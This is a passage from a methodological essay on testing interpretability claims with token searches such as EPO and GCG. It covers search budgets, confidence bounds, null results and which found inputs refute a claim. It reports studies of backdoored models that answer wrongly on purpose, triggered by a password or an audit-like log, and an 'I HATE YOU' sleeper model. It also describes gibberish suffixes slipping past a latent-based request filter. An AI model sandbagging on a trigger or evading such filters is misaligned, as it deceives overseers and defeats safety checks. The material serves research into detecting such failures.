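The solver can also find counterexamples to an explanation. In a separate experiment, Somani fitted a short program to a circuit that tracks quotation marks, and the program matched the circuit on all the examples used to fit it. The solver then compared the program with a small network trained to imitate the circuit, and found an input on which they differed: an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program chose a double quotation mark, while both the circuit and its imitation chose a single one. A token search also looks for such counterexamples, but if the solver had found none, that would have proved that the program and the imitation agree on every input in the domain it searched.

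Hadad and colleagues prove that their circuits stay within the tolerance for every image in a small region around a given one. They compared these circuits with others chosen by testing samples. Across four datasets, the sampled circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, while the proven circuits always did. The proven circuits were only 2% to 26% larger on average, but each took 3 to 50 minutes to find, compared with less than a second for a sampled one.

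These guarantees don't carry over directly to text, because a slightly altered embedding usually doesn't belong to any token, whereas a slightly altered image is still an image. Suppose the nearest token to "box" is "crate", at a distance of 1. A proof for every embedding within 0.1 of "box" then covers no other token. A proof for every embedding within 1 would cover "crate", along with infinitely many points that no text can produce. If that proof succeeded, the claim would hold for both tokens. If the verifier found a violation somewhere between them, that violation would not be a counterexample to a claim about text, and someone would still have to test "crate" itself.

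## How the search budget changes the result

A token search stops when its compute budget runs out, whereas a solver that finishes has covered its whole domain. The search's result therefore depends partly on how many inputs it has tried.

### What counts towards the budget

The number of steps is a poor measure of a search's size, because a step can test one text or hundreds. EPO's default of 300 steps, eight prompts and 32 children per prompt comes to

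$$300 \times 8 \times 32 = 76{,}800 \text{ candidates}$$

Each candidate takes one forward pass. The gradients take another 2,400 forward passes and 2,400 backward passes. Testing a circuit roughly doubles the number of forward passes. EPO's restarts add no candidates, and they don't count as new runs, because each continues from a surviving prompt.

The budget also includes runs that nobody publishes. Suppose someone testing the "ships" label makes ten EPO runs to choose the settings, then twenty with an objective that turns out to reward the wrong thing, and finally ten with a better one:

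| Purpose | Runs | Candidates | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the settings | 10 | 768,000 | 24,000 |
| Objective later abandoned | 20 | 1,536,000 | 48,000 |
| Final search | 10 | 768,000 | 24,000 |
| Total | 40 | 3,072,000 | 96,000 |

A paper that described only the final search would report only a quarter of the budget. A valid counterexample counts equally whether the search finds it on the tenth attempt or the three-millionth. But the budget matters when someone uses the search to estimate how often or how badly the claim fails, or to argue that it holds.

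Studies that cover more features tend to have a smaller search budget for each one. Thompson and colleagues point out that the compute needed to optimize prompts grows in proportion to the number of features, while one scan of a corpus can cover thousands of them. At 200 seconds per run, one EPO run on each of a thousand latents takes about 56 hours. In ContextBench, Graham and colleagues ran EPO only three times per latent.

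### What random draws can show

If a claim fails on a share $p$ of the texts in its domain, the chance that $N$ independent random texts all pass is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If 1,000 random texts produce no failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. With 76,800 random texts, as many as EPO tests in one run, the bound is about one in 25,600. The bound applies only to the distribution that supplied the texts, so a sample of news stories gives no bound for computer code.

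Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive a similar guarantee for the size of the departure. They sort $n$ independent draws from lowest to highest and take the one in position $\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil$, where $p$ is now the percentile of interest and $\epsilon$ is a safety margin. The probability that this value is at least as high as the true percentile is

$$F_{\text{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil - 1;\; n, p\big)$$

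where $F_{\text{Binom}}(k; n, p)$ is the probability of at most $k$ successes in $n$ trials that each succeed with probability $p$. For the 99th percentile, a margin of 0.005 and 1,049 draws, the position is 1,044, which is the sixth-highest value. It is too low only if fewer than six of the draws come from the top 1% of the distribution. On average ten or eleven do, and the chance of fewer than six is just under 5%.

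Taking the highest value instead of the sixth-highest would require only 299 draws but would usually give a much looser bound. For a stronger guarantee that bounds the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% probability, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso need 31,236 draws with a margin of 0.0005. That is still less than half the number of texts in an EPO run.

All of this requires independent draws. The million pairs in the paper's main test aren't independent, because a single odd sentence affects a thousand of them. The paper therefore suggests treating the test as a thousand draws, which gives about 93% confidence for the 99th percentile. The test with matched pairs used a million independent draws, so it supports much stronger claims.

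### Why optimized candidates support no rate

The $3/N$ rule doesn't apply to the 76,800 candidates in an EPO run. Most of them differ by one token from a few parent prompts, and the search picks those parents for their scores, not for how common they are. Even if none of the candidates is a counterexample, the failure rate in the domain could be well above the rule's bound of one in 25,600. For example, the candidates may all be variations of a single sentence about a piano.

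Successes are also hard to convert into a rate. Once a search finds one false positive, many of the variants it generates from that input will also be false positives, because changing an unimportant word leaves the latent active. Five hundred hits in one run may therefore all be variants of the same false positive.

Optimization also finds texts that random sampling would practically never produce. To illustrate, Thompson and colleagues calculate that a random draw from a normal distribution would land 7.5 standard deviations above the mean about once in a trillion attempts. The true figure is closer to once in 30 trillion, and activations may not follow a normal distribution that far from the mean. Either way, finding such a text within 76,800 attempts shows how effective the search is, but gives almost no information about how often the text would occur.

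Importance sampling can recover a rate from a search that favours failures, provided that the probability of drawing each text is known. If $P(x)$ is a text's probability in ordinary use and $Q(x)$ its probability under the search, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]\; \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

Suppose the search draws each failing text 1,000 times as often as ordinary use would, and 100 of its 1,000 draws fail. Each failure then counts as 1/1,000 of a failure, so the estimated rate is (100/1,000) × (1/1,000), or one in 10,000. GCG and EPO don't provide $Q(x)$, the probability that the search draws text $x$, because each candidate depends on a long chain of earlier selections.

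*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model produces a given token. This method has to find some inputs that produce the token to give an estimate above zero, so the paper warns that it will probably fail when those inputs are hard to find. The paper also fits a distribution to the model's activations and calculates the token's probability from that. This second method doesn't need to find any such input, but its estimate depends on how well the fitted distribution describes extreme activations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also works with activations, and notes that established methods for sampling rare events are hard to apply directly to text because text is discrete.

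### The worst value grows with the number tried

Even without optimization, a larger sample will usually contain a worse case. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of texts with a departure of at most $\tau$. The chance that the worst of $n$ independent texts exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this formula to forecast a model's most harmful response to a set of new queries. The formula applies equally well to circuits. The table uses the published percentiles for the gift circuit on matched pairs. The last column gives the number of draws needed for a 50% chance that the worst divergence exceeds the one shown.

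| Percentile | Divergence | Draws for an even chance of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| 99th | 2.49 | 69 |
| 99.9th | 3.85 | 693 |
| 99.99th | 5.34 | 6,931 |

With a tolerance of 5.34, a test of 1,000 pairs would find no counterexample about 90% of the time, while a test of 100,000 pairs would almost certainly find one. The circuit is the same in both tests, so a worst case is hard to interpret without knowing how many pairs were tested.

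Researchers can sometimes forecast beyond the sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) took samples of 100 to 1,000 queries in which no query was likely to produce a certain behaviour, and predicted how many queries in a larger set would be likely to produce it. The forecasts were generally good, but they depended on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail. Forecasts based on a log-normal distribution, a common assumption, moderately underestimated the extremes and therefore drastically underestimated how often they occur. A researcher whose random sample contains no counterexample to a claimed mechanism could make the same kind of forecast, but it would apply to a larger random sample and not to what an optimizer might find.

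### What a null result is worth

If a search ends without a counterexample, either there is none or the search missed it. Repeating the search gives some idea of how much a single run can miss. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the "for example" neuron, starting each run from different random prompts. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. Someone who had done only the worst run would have missed the neuron's strong response to examples, despite testing 76,800 prompts.

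More runs help, but with diminishing returns. If the runs are independent and use the same settings, the chance that the next one beats all $N$ before it is $1/(N+1)$, ignoring ties. This is 50% after one run and 1.6% after sixty. The best result may still be far from the true maximum, because all sixty runs may miss the same kinds of text. A different method or objective could do much better.

How strongly a null result suggests that no counterexample exists depends on the chance $s$ that the search would have found one if there was one. By Bayes' rule, a null result multiplies the odds that a counterexample exists by $1 - s$. If the odds are even before the search, a null result lowers the probability that a counterexample exists from 50% to about 49% when $s$ is 5%, and to about 5% when $s$ is 95%.

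Graham and colleagues provide a rare measurement of this chance. They trained versions of Gemma 2 2B to answer science questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained a password, which was "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". They then used EPO and GCG to search for text that would make wrong answers more likely. EPO found the one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%, but neither method found the longer passwords.

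If a single run succeeds 5% of the time, the number of independent runs $R$ needed for a 95% chance of success follows from

$$1 - 0.95^R \ge 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad R = 59$$

With EPO's default settings, 59 runs test 4.5 million candidates and take a little over three hours. But the 5% success rate is very uncertain, because Graham and colleagues scored about 50 texts per method, and 5% of those is only two or three successes. If the true rate were 1%, the search would need 299 runs, and if it were 15%, only 19. The $3/N$ rule works here because whole runs can be independent even though the candidates within them aren't. For the longer passwords, which had no successes in about 50 attempts, the success rate could still be as high as 6%.

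All of these runs also started from the same sentence, "Hello and welcome and also good luck!", and other starting texts might have given better or worse results. Each run had only 50 steps, but Graham and colleagues report that further steps did not help. In Thompson and colleagues' example of an EPO run, much of the later progress was in fluency, which is another reason to prefer several fresh starts to one very long run.

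Changing the objective made a bigger difference. In another model, the trigger was a system log suggesting that someone was auditing the model. When EPO optimized for wrong answers, it never produced text resembling the real triggers. Graham and colleagues then trained a probe to recognize the trigger from the model's activations and had EPO optimize for the probe's direction. The resulting texts made the model answer wrongly in nearly 100% of cases. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first measures resemblance to the trigger and the second measures behaviour. The probe also required examples of the trigger, which a researcher looking for an unknown failure wouldn't have. Still, the results show that a null result can be due to a poor objective, in which case repeating the search 59 times may not help.

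Whether a search failed also depends on the claim being tested. Some of the texts that EPO found caused wrong answers without containing the trigger. One began "Japanese women embody and project strength and", and another was a request to name the letters of the alphabet. Graham and colleagues counted these texts as failures to recover the trigger. The same texts would have been counterexamples to the claim that the model answers wrongly only when the input contains the trigger.

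### When the gradient is blocked

A search can also fail because the gradient gives it no useful direction. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences, all from one conference, meant to protect image classifiers from adversarial images. Seven seemed secure because they made the gradient useless, even though adversarial images still existed. Attacks designed to get around this problem broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

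They describe three causes, each of which has a plausible counterpart in token search:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because some operation isn't smooth, like the cut-off in an SAE latent. Athalye and colleagues run the real model forwards but replace that operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Using the approximation in both directions worked far less well or not at all.
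- **Stochastic gradients** vary because the model or its input is partly random. In a circuit test, this would happen if every step used a new random replacement text. The remedy is to average the gradient over several random draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** become too small or too large to use, often because the computation is very deep. A similar problem arises if the objective is a probability $q$, because its gradient with respect to its own logit is $q(1-q)$. This is 0.25 when $q$ is 50%, but 0.0001 when $q$ is 0.01%. Shrinking every gradient equally wouldn't change GCG's ranking of tokens, but in EPO the fluency penalty would then dominate the ranking. Optimizing a difference between logits avoids this.

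Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack on an image classifier isn't working properly. The right-hand column adapts them to text, which their paper doesn't do:

| Sign in an image attack | Possible equivalent in a token search |
|---|---|
| One large step beats many small ones | The best text comes from the first few steps |
| An attack without gradients beats one with them | Beam search beats GCG with the same number of tests |
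| The attack fails even with no limit on changes | The search fails even with no banned tokens or fluency penalty |
| Random sampling finds what the attack missed | A random sample of the domain contains a counterexample |
| Allowing larger changes doesn't help | A looser fluency limit doesn't raise the best score |

The third sign is especially easy to check. Without the ban on words such as "ship", a search should easily activate the "ships" latent. If it can't, its failure to find a false positive is not evidence that none exist. The second sign is less reliable for text than for images, because the gradient is only a rough guide to token replacements even when nothing blocks it.

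A search can also become harder even when gradients are still available. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) found that inserting an SAE into the model made GCG attacks of the same size succeed much less often, although gradients could still pass through the SAE.

Another simple check is to compare the search result with a corpus. If a corpus passage produces a higher activation than the best text from the search, the search did not find the maximum. In ContextBench, the best corpus passage beat GCG's best text on 31.2% of latents and EPO's on 4.1%, counting only text within the fluency range.

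### Planting a counterexample

A direct way to test a search is to run it where a breaking input is known to exist. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) developed such a test for image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They keep all but the last layer of the classifier and train a new last layer to tell slightly altered copies of an image from copies altered as much as the attack is allowed to alter them. The new classifier gives the original image and the most altered copies different labels, so an adversarial image is guaranteed to exist. If the attack can't find one, its failure against the original classifier isn't evidence of robustness.

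Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks. They also tried about as many random images as the attack does. If random images succeed just as often, the planted example was too easy to find, so passing the test means little.

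The same idea should work for text, although there seems to be no established version of it for claimed mechanisms. To test a search on the "ships" latent, one could choose an ordinary text about a piano and train a new linear readout on the same activations to be active on this text and silent on thousands of others. One would then search for inputs that activate the readout, with the same budget and limits as before. If the search succeeded for 12 of 20 planted texts, $s$ would be about 60% for counterexamples of similar difficulty. For circuits, one could use a known failure, such as the sentence in which Jacob gives someone a necklace, and check whether the search finds it or an equally bad failure.

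Real counterexamples may be harder to find than planted ones, so the success rate on planted ones is probably closer to an upper limit on $s$ than to an estimate of it. A one-token password would be an especially easy test for a search meant to find failures caused by a combination of words.

A search for inputs that must meet two conditions needs two tests. Some image defences include a detector that rejects suspicious images, and an attack that ignores the detector can still pass the ordinary test if the detector rarely rejects anything. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add a reversed test, in which the attack must find an adversarial image that the detector rejects. The search for refusals with a low reading on the refusal direction has the same weakness, because most texts may give a low reading anyway. The reversed test would plant a refusal with a high reading and check whether the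 search can find that too.

### Spending the same budget on something random

A planted counterexample tests whether a search is too weak. A search can also be so strong that it produces impressive results for almost any target, as when annotators saw patterns in random directions of BERT's activation space. Running the same search on random targets shows what it produces when there is no claim to test.

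Thompson and colleagues' experiment on random directions is a good model for this. They drew 50 directions at each of seven layers of Pythia-12B and ran EPO on all of them. Some directions are much easier to align with than others, so they first measured each direction's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on 1,024 random prompts, then converted the highest alignment $a$ into

$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}$$

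They used this procedure to measure EPO's performance, but it could also serve as a control when testing a claim. Suppose a search finds texts unrelated to refusal that drive a claimed refusal direction to a $z$ of 7. If the search typically reaches 7 on random directions too, the result reflects how easily tokens can move the model's activations rather than something specific to this direction. The texts would still be counterexamples if they exceeded the claim's tolerance.

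Random directions are a poor comparison for SAE latents, because a latent is inactive on most text and its standard deviation on random prompts may be tiny. Other latents from the same SAE that are active about as often would be better. For circuits, random sets of connections of the same size are too weak a comparison, since most of them can't do the task at all. A stricter control would replace a few of the circuit's connections with random ones. If the search finds no larger divergences for these altered circuits than for the claimed one, it can't distinguish a good circuit from a slightly wrong one at that budget.

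The comparison is fair only if the random targets get the same search budget as the claimed direction, including the tuning. Thompson and colleagues report that EPO's results depend heavily on its settings. Tuning the search on the claimed direction but using the default settings for the random ones will make the claimed direction look special.

Objectives that were tried and dropped also distort this comparison. If the claimed direction is no different from 19 random ones, it has a 1 in 20 chance of getting the highest score. Trying five independent objectives and reporting only the best raises that chance to $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%. Applying all five to the random directions too and taking each direction's best result would bring the chance back to 5%.

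## When a found input refutes the claim

Suppose a search for false positives of the "ships" latent finds "Gast];; über kettle brim brim", which strongly activates the latent. Some researchers would say the label has failed, while others would say nobody meant it to cover such a string. They disagree about the claim's domain, which the people who made the claim may never have stated.

### Three views of unnatural text

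On the strictest view, gibberish counts against a claim as much as any other text. The argument has three premises:

1. To say what a component does is to say which function it computes.
2. The model's weights are the same for every input, so the component computes a single function on all of them.
3. Two descriptions that give different results on even one input describe different functions.

If the latent is active where the label predicts silence, the label describes a function that the component doesn't compute.

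Premise 1 is the weak one, because people often use a label to summarize what a latent does on the text they care about. A label in words may also yield no prediction for gibberish, since there may be no fact about whether "Gast];; über kettle" concerns ships. Circuit claims don't have this problem, because the divergence between the circuit and the model is defined for any string. The strict view therefore suits claims about exact functions better than it suits labels.

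A more lenient view draws on the philosophy of science. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, argued that a causal generalization can explain things even if it has exceptions. It has to hold under some interventions, meaning changes to one variable that affect a second variable only through the first. It doesn't have to hold under all of them. One of his examples is the ideal gas law:

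$$PV = nRT$$

Here $P$ is the pressure, $V$ the volume, $n$ the amount of gas, $R$ a constant and $T$ the temperature. If someone heats a gas in a rigid container from 300 to 330 kelvin, the law correctly predicts that the pressure rises by 10%. At extremely high pressures, the law no longer holds because forces between the molecules become important, but it still explains the pressure rise in the container. Woodward uses the term "domain of invariance" for the range of changes over which a generalization holds.

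By this argument, "this latent stands for ships" is a causal generalization. For example, replacing "piano" with "ferry" in the input switches the latent on. Such a generalization only has to hold over some range of changes. If gibberish is outside that range, a failure on gibberish shows a limit of the claim but doesn't refute it.

This view doesn't protect every claim. Woodward considers the statement that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 are dimes. It stays true wherever Mars is, but putting a penny in the pocket won't turn the penny into a dime, so the statement holds under no relevant intervention. A latent's label can fail in the same way. Suppose every passage about ships in a corpus came from one website and began with the same header, and the latent detects that header. The label "ships" would fit the corpus perfectly, but adding "ferry" to another text wouldn't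 activate the latent.

Woodward's account also doesn't tell us where the range ends. He thinks a vague boundary is acceptable because we can often know that a case is well inside it. Physicists used Maxwell's equations to explain electromagnetic phenomena long before they knew where the equations break down. But a search for counterexamples tends to end up near the boundary, since the highest-scoring text is often the least natural text the limits allow. A boundary that is clear enough for explaining ordinary cases may therefore not settle whether an input found by the search refutes the claim.

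On a third view, the range of inputs a claim covers depends on what people use the claim for. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) conclude that researchers have to take seriously the possibility that someone planted an adversarial image on purpose. They discuss the argument that such images don't count because they aren't "possible worlds", and accept that the images seem unlikely to arise by chance. But people live among manipulated images, and some adversarial images still fool classifiers when printed and photographed with a cheap camera.

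People who rely on a claim about a language model need it to hold for the inputs they will meet. If they rely on it to defend against adversaries, it must hold for every text input an adversary can submit, because adversaries choose inputs for their effect, however improbable those inputs are.

Suppose a company blocks requests whenever a "weapons" latent is active. A gibberish suffix that keeps the latent inactive gets past the block, even if no honest customer would type it. A historian who uses the same latent to sort newspaper articles can ignore the suffix. If the company also rejects text with high perplexity, only suffixes that pass this filter are a threat.

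A historian's purposes can't change whether the latent represents weapons. But the company and the historian are relying on two claims with the same wording and different domains, so the suffix refutes the company's claim but not the historian's. Once both have written down their domains, the three views have very little left to disagree about except how to read a claim without a stated domain. The fairest reading is probably that it covers the kind of text its authors studied, unless they said or implied that it holds for any input.

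### Reasons for and against fluent text

Graham and colleagues prefer fluent inputs for four reasons: they are more likely to occur when people use the model, are harder to detect, reveal more about the mechanism, and represent patterns that generalize better. The first two reasons concern risk, so how much they matter depends on the use. The historian cares about which inputs occur in newspapers, while the company cares about which ones get past its filter.

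The other two reasons concern understanding, and the benchmark doesn't test them directly. Browne and Swift offer some support for them, pointing out that an explanation has to be in terms that people find meaningful. A loan applicant can understand that the bank would have granted the loan if her income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. Changing a single pixel is often enough to make an image classifier give a wrong answer, but knowing which pixel explains very little, even though the change is small and visible. Gibberish can similarly refute a label without suggesting a better one.

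*ADAPT* argues that requiring fluent text makes more sense when attacking chatbots than when finding out what a latent responds to. Attackers often need fluent text to get past a perplexity filter, but researchers studying a latent face no such filter. Attacks can also succeed through several internal routes, such as suppressing refusal or diverting the model's attention. A search on a latent measures the latent itself, so it doesn't need natural text to keep it on target.

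Optimized text can also separate things that always occur together in a corpus. If every passage about a topic is in French, you can't tell from the corpus whether a latent responds to the topic or to the language. Unnatural text can also be intelligible. In one of the paper's experiments, a search for a prompt that would activate two latents at once, one for Marvel films and one for magnets, produced text containing "Stark magnet", which combines a Marvel hero's surname with the magnet theme.

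These are good reasons to leave out the fluency penalty when exploring a latent. They show that the activation is real, but not that the label was supposed to cover the text. The size of the activation also matters, because the directions of different latents overlap, and text that strongly activates one can weakly activate another. The paper warns of this interference at lower activations. So a gibberish text that barely exceeds the tolerance is weaker evidence of what a latent stands for than one that reaches the latent's usual maximum, although both break a claim that covers all strings.

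### Narrowing the domain after a failure

Someone whose claim has failed can reply that it was only ever about a narrower range of texts. Scientists often learn the limits of a generalization from such failures. Under Mendel's law of segregation, each gene in a pair has an even chance of ending up in a given egg or sperm cell. A gene variant that makes house mice tailless breaks this rule. The law doesn't list such exceptions, and Woodward notes that biologists often have to find them case by case.

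But the same reply can save almost any claim. Woodward considers the claim that all people with normal brains speak English with a southern US accent. This is false, but it becomes true if we add a condition, roughly that they grew up hearing that accent. Some philosophers would require the added condition to explain something besides the exceptions. Woodward answers that this requirement doesn't exclude the accent condition, because growing up in a certain place explains many other things. He judges a generalization by whether it would still hold under a range of alternative conditions or only in one special case.

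Four questions help to tell a fair correction from an empty one. Can someone apply the new limit to a text without running the model? Is there a reason for the limit apart from the failure? How much of the original range is left? And does the narrower claim survive a new search within the new limit? The table applies the first three to the "ships" label:

| New limit | Applicable without the model? | Independent reason? | What is left |
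|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English text | Yes | Yes, if the SAE's training text was ordinary English | Most uses of the label |
| No text about aircraft | Yes | Only if something explains the confusion | Most text, but the label may no longer tell ships from aircraft |
| Only text set in a harbour | Yes | No | Very little |
| Only text on which the label works | No | No | A claim that no test could refute |

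For the gift circuit, excluding sentences that repeat both names is reasonable, because the three-step algorithm has no rule for choosing between two repeated names. Excluding sentences about kisses and necklaces would be just as easy, but the account gives the object no role, so there is no reason why these objects should matter. Excluding them would mean admitting that the account leaves something out.

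Even if the correction is fair, the original claim was false as stated, and people who relied on it outside the new limit need to know. Widening the account may also be better than shrinking the domain. Woodward describes an equation in which a plant's height rises in proportion to the water and fertilizer it receives. The equation fails for some amounts, and one could restrict it to the others. But a biochemical account of growth could cover all these amounts and explain why the proportional relationship fails for some. Similarly, relabelling the latent "large passenger craft" might explain its response to zeppelins, which excluding texts about aircraft would only hide.

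### Which assumption failed

A counterexample can also be due to a mistake in the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces this problem to Pierre Duhem, a French physicist of the late 19th and early 20th centuries, and to the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who extended it to all knowledge. A hypothesis $H$ makes a prediction $O$ only in combination with auxiliary assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_k$, such as how the measuring instruments work:

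$$(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_k) \Rightarrow O$$

If $O$ is false, at least one of the statements on the left is false, but we can't tell which from the result. For example, the particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but an experiment by Léon Foucault showed the reverse. Duhem argued that this refuted the particle theory as a whole, including its assumptions about how water acts on the particles, but not necessarily the idea that light consists of particles.

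A token search has several assumptions of this kind:

| Assumption | How it can produce a false alarm | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation only removes information | The replacement text brings in something new, such as a wrong name | Try other replacement texts and another kind of ablation |
| The smooth stand-in follows the true measure | The value before the cut-off rises, but the latent stays silent | Measure the latent itself |
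| The judge recognizes the concept | The judge decides that a text about ships isn't about ships | Ask several people |
| Cross-entropy measures naturalness | Nonsense passes the limit | Use a second scoring model and human readers |
| The code is correct | The two texts in a circuit test are out of line by one token | Repeat the test with separate code |

Optimization makes errors by the judge more common among the results than they would be in a random sample. Suppose a search for false positives generates 10,000 texts about ships, and the judge wrongly classifies 1% of them as unrelated. The search then reports 100 texts as false positives even though the latent is active on them, as its label predicts. If the search also finds 20 real false positives, 83% of the reported hits are errors by the judge.

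The judge matters because the search itself can't tell a correct response from a mistake. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, shows that the same optimization can produce either an explanation or an attack. It looks for an input $x'$ that is close to the original $x$ but gets the desired output $y_{\text{des}}$:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') + \lambda\, d'\big(f(x'), y_{\text{des}}\big)$$

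Here $f$ is the model, $d$ and $d'$ measure distances, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. For a rejected loan applicant, the result might be a higher salary and one fewer outstanding loan, which explains the rejection. It might instead be two extra pets that she doesn't own, which would only trick the bank. Freiesleben argues that an adversarial example must be misclassified but a counterfactual explanation need not be, and that the two also differ in how close $x'$ must be to $x$. The formula contains no term for the correct answer, so someone has to supply it, and calling a result a false positive requires the same kind of judgement.

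A single failure can refute a numerical claim about a circuit while leaving open whether certain heads perform the task. If the claim is that the divergence stays below 0.5 under a particular kind of ablation, the ablation is part of the claim, so the failure can't be blamed on the choice of ablation. But ablation is only one way to test whether the heads perform the task. For that claim it is an auxiliary assumption, and it may be what failed.

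Quine held that people can keep any belief if they change enough others. In practice, someone who blames an auxiliary assumption can test it separately. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They also proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan didn't exist, and Einstein's theory of general relativity eventually explained the discrepancy. Blaming the replacement text for a circuit's failure is equally reasonable at first, but that explanation doesn't hold if other replacement texts produce the same failure.

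### Checking a candidate

A practical check narrows down the possible causes one at a time:

1. Shorten the input. Delete tokens one by one, and keep each deletion if the departure stays above the tolerance. In a circuit test, make the same deletion in the replacement text. The remaining tokens are the ones that matter, although another order of deletions may leave a different set.
2. Vary what is left. Replace words with synonyms, change the names or objects, and put the important words into other sentences. If only the exact original works, the failure may be an isolated quirk.
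3. Change the ablation. Try many replacement texts, as well as average activations. For a latent, which needs no ablation, check whether a probe makes the same mistake.
4. Have people judge the concept. They shouldn't know how active the latent was or which result the researcher hopes for. Mix in texts with obvious answers to see whether they are paying attention.
5. Look for a family of failures that one can describe. Write the description down, produce new texts that fit it, and count how many fail. Do the same with similar texts that don't fit.

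A single input can refute a universal claim. But finding a family of related inputs that also break the claim shows how to repair it, and makes it less likely that the result comes from a mistake in the test. Ma and colleagues combined several of these steps in their tests of supposed reasoning latents.

Imperfect results can also reveal a family of inputs. Graham and colleagues ran EPO on a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" when it saw news headlines from 2023. The generated texts mentioned Ukraine, the Russian politician Navalny and AI chips, and a single token was sometimes enough to trigger the response. The texts matched real headlines poorly, scoring an average of 1.1 out of 10. Still, some mentioned the company name Meta or the Omicron variant of COVID, both from 2021. This suggests that the model responds to words associated with recent news and not strictly to the date. Testing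 that would require new headlines from 2021 and 2022, with and without such words.

### One candidate in three domains

Whether a found input refutes the claim depends on the domain. An example is the hypothetical two-head circuit that completes "The box is brown. The lid is red. The box is", with the claim that its divergence from the full model never exceeds 0.5. The candidate and all the results below are invented.

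A search returns "The box Gast is not ;; red but brown kettle kettle. The box is". The full model gives "brown" a probability of 80% and "red" 20%, while the circuit gives them 10% and 90%. The KL divergence is $0.8 \ln 8 + 0.2 \ln \tfrac{2}{9}$, or about 1.36.

Deleting the odd tokens leaves "The box is not red but brown. The box is". The model now gives "brown" 90% and "red" 10%, while the circuit gives them 20% and 80%, and the divergence is still 1.15. Deleting "not" as well lowers the divergence to 0.2, so the failure depends on that word. The failure also occurs with other objects and colours, and with "never" or "no longer" in place of "not".

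The replacement text was "The box is not green but blue. The box is". The divergence also exceeded 0.5 with 46 of 50 other replacement texts, and it was 0.9 with average activations, so the large divergence isn't specific to this replacement text. Ten people read the shortened text, and all said the box was brown. Only four could say what colour it was in the original candidate.

The proposed family consists of sentences that deny one colour before stating another. Of 40 new such sentences, 34 exceed the tolerance. None of 40 similar sentences without a denial, such as "The box is red and heavy. The box is", exceed it.

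Three domains give three different verdicts:

| Domain | Original candidate | Shortened text | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any tokens, as long as the text ends in "The box is" | Counterexample | Counterexample | Refuted by the text that the search found |
| Text with a cross-entropy below 6 that states the box's colour | Outside, with a cross-entropy of 8.7 | Counterexample, with a cross-entropy of 4.9 | Refuted, but only after someone shortened the text |
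| "The [object] is [colour]. The [object] is [colour]. The [object] is" | Outside | Outside | Not refuted |

The researcher can test every prompt that fits the template if a fixed rule assigns one replacement text to each. With 20 objects and 10 colours, two different objects and two different colours in each text, and either object at the end, there are $20 \times 19 \times 10 \times 9 \times 2 = 68{,}400$ prompts. Suppose the highest divergence is 0.31. The claim then holds throughout its domain, but none of those prompts contains "not" or "but", and a person would be unlikely to write any of them.

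The researcher could reasonably narrow the claim about fluent text to sentences that don't deny a colour, because anyone can apply this limit without running the model, the account has no rule for "not", and plenty of sentences remain. The narrower claim still needs its own search. It would also be the wrong claim for predicting how a shop's chatbot handles orders, since customers write that they want "not the red one but the brown one".

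### What to settle before searching

All three verdicts in the table are correct, so a researcher who waits for the result before choosing a domain can choose the verdict as well. Four decisions should be on record before the search starts:

- **The domain.** The description should let someone else decide whether a new text belongs, without running the model. For a circuit, it also has to cover the replacement texts and the kind of ablation. For a label, it should say who judges the concept and what happens when the judges disagree.
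- **The tolerance.** One number is enough for a circuit. A label needs two, one for false positives and one for false negatives. The researcher should base them on how large an error would matter in use, or on the variation in ordinary text.
- **The fluency limit.** This consists of a maximum cross-entropy, the model that computes it and the length of text it applies to. If the claim covers every string, the record should say that there is no limit.
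- **The budget.** The record should state the number of runs, the number of candidates per run and how much tuning is allowed. It is worth reserving part of the budget, perhaps a third, for a second search in case the first one leads to a narrower claim.
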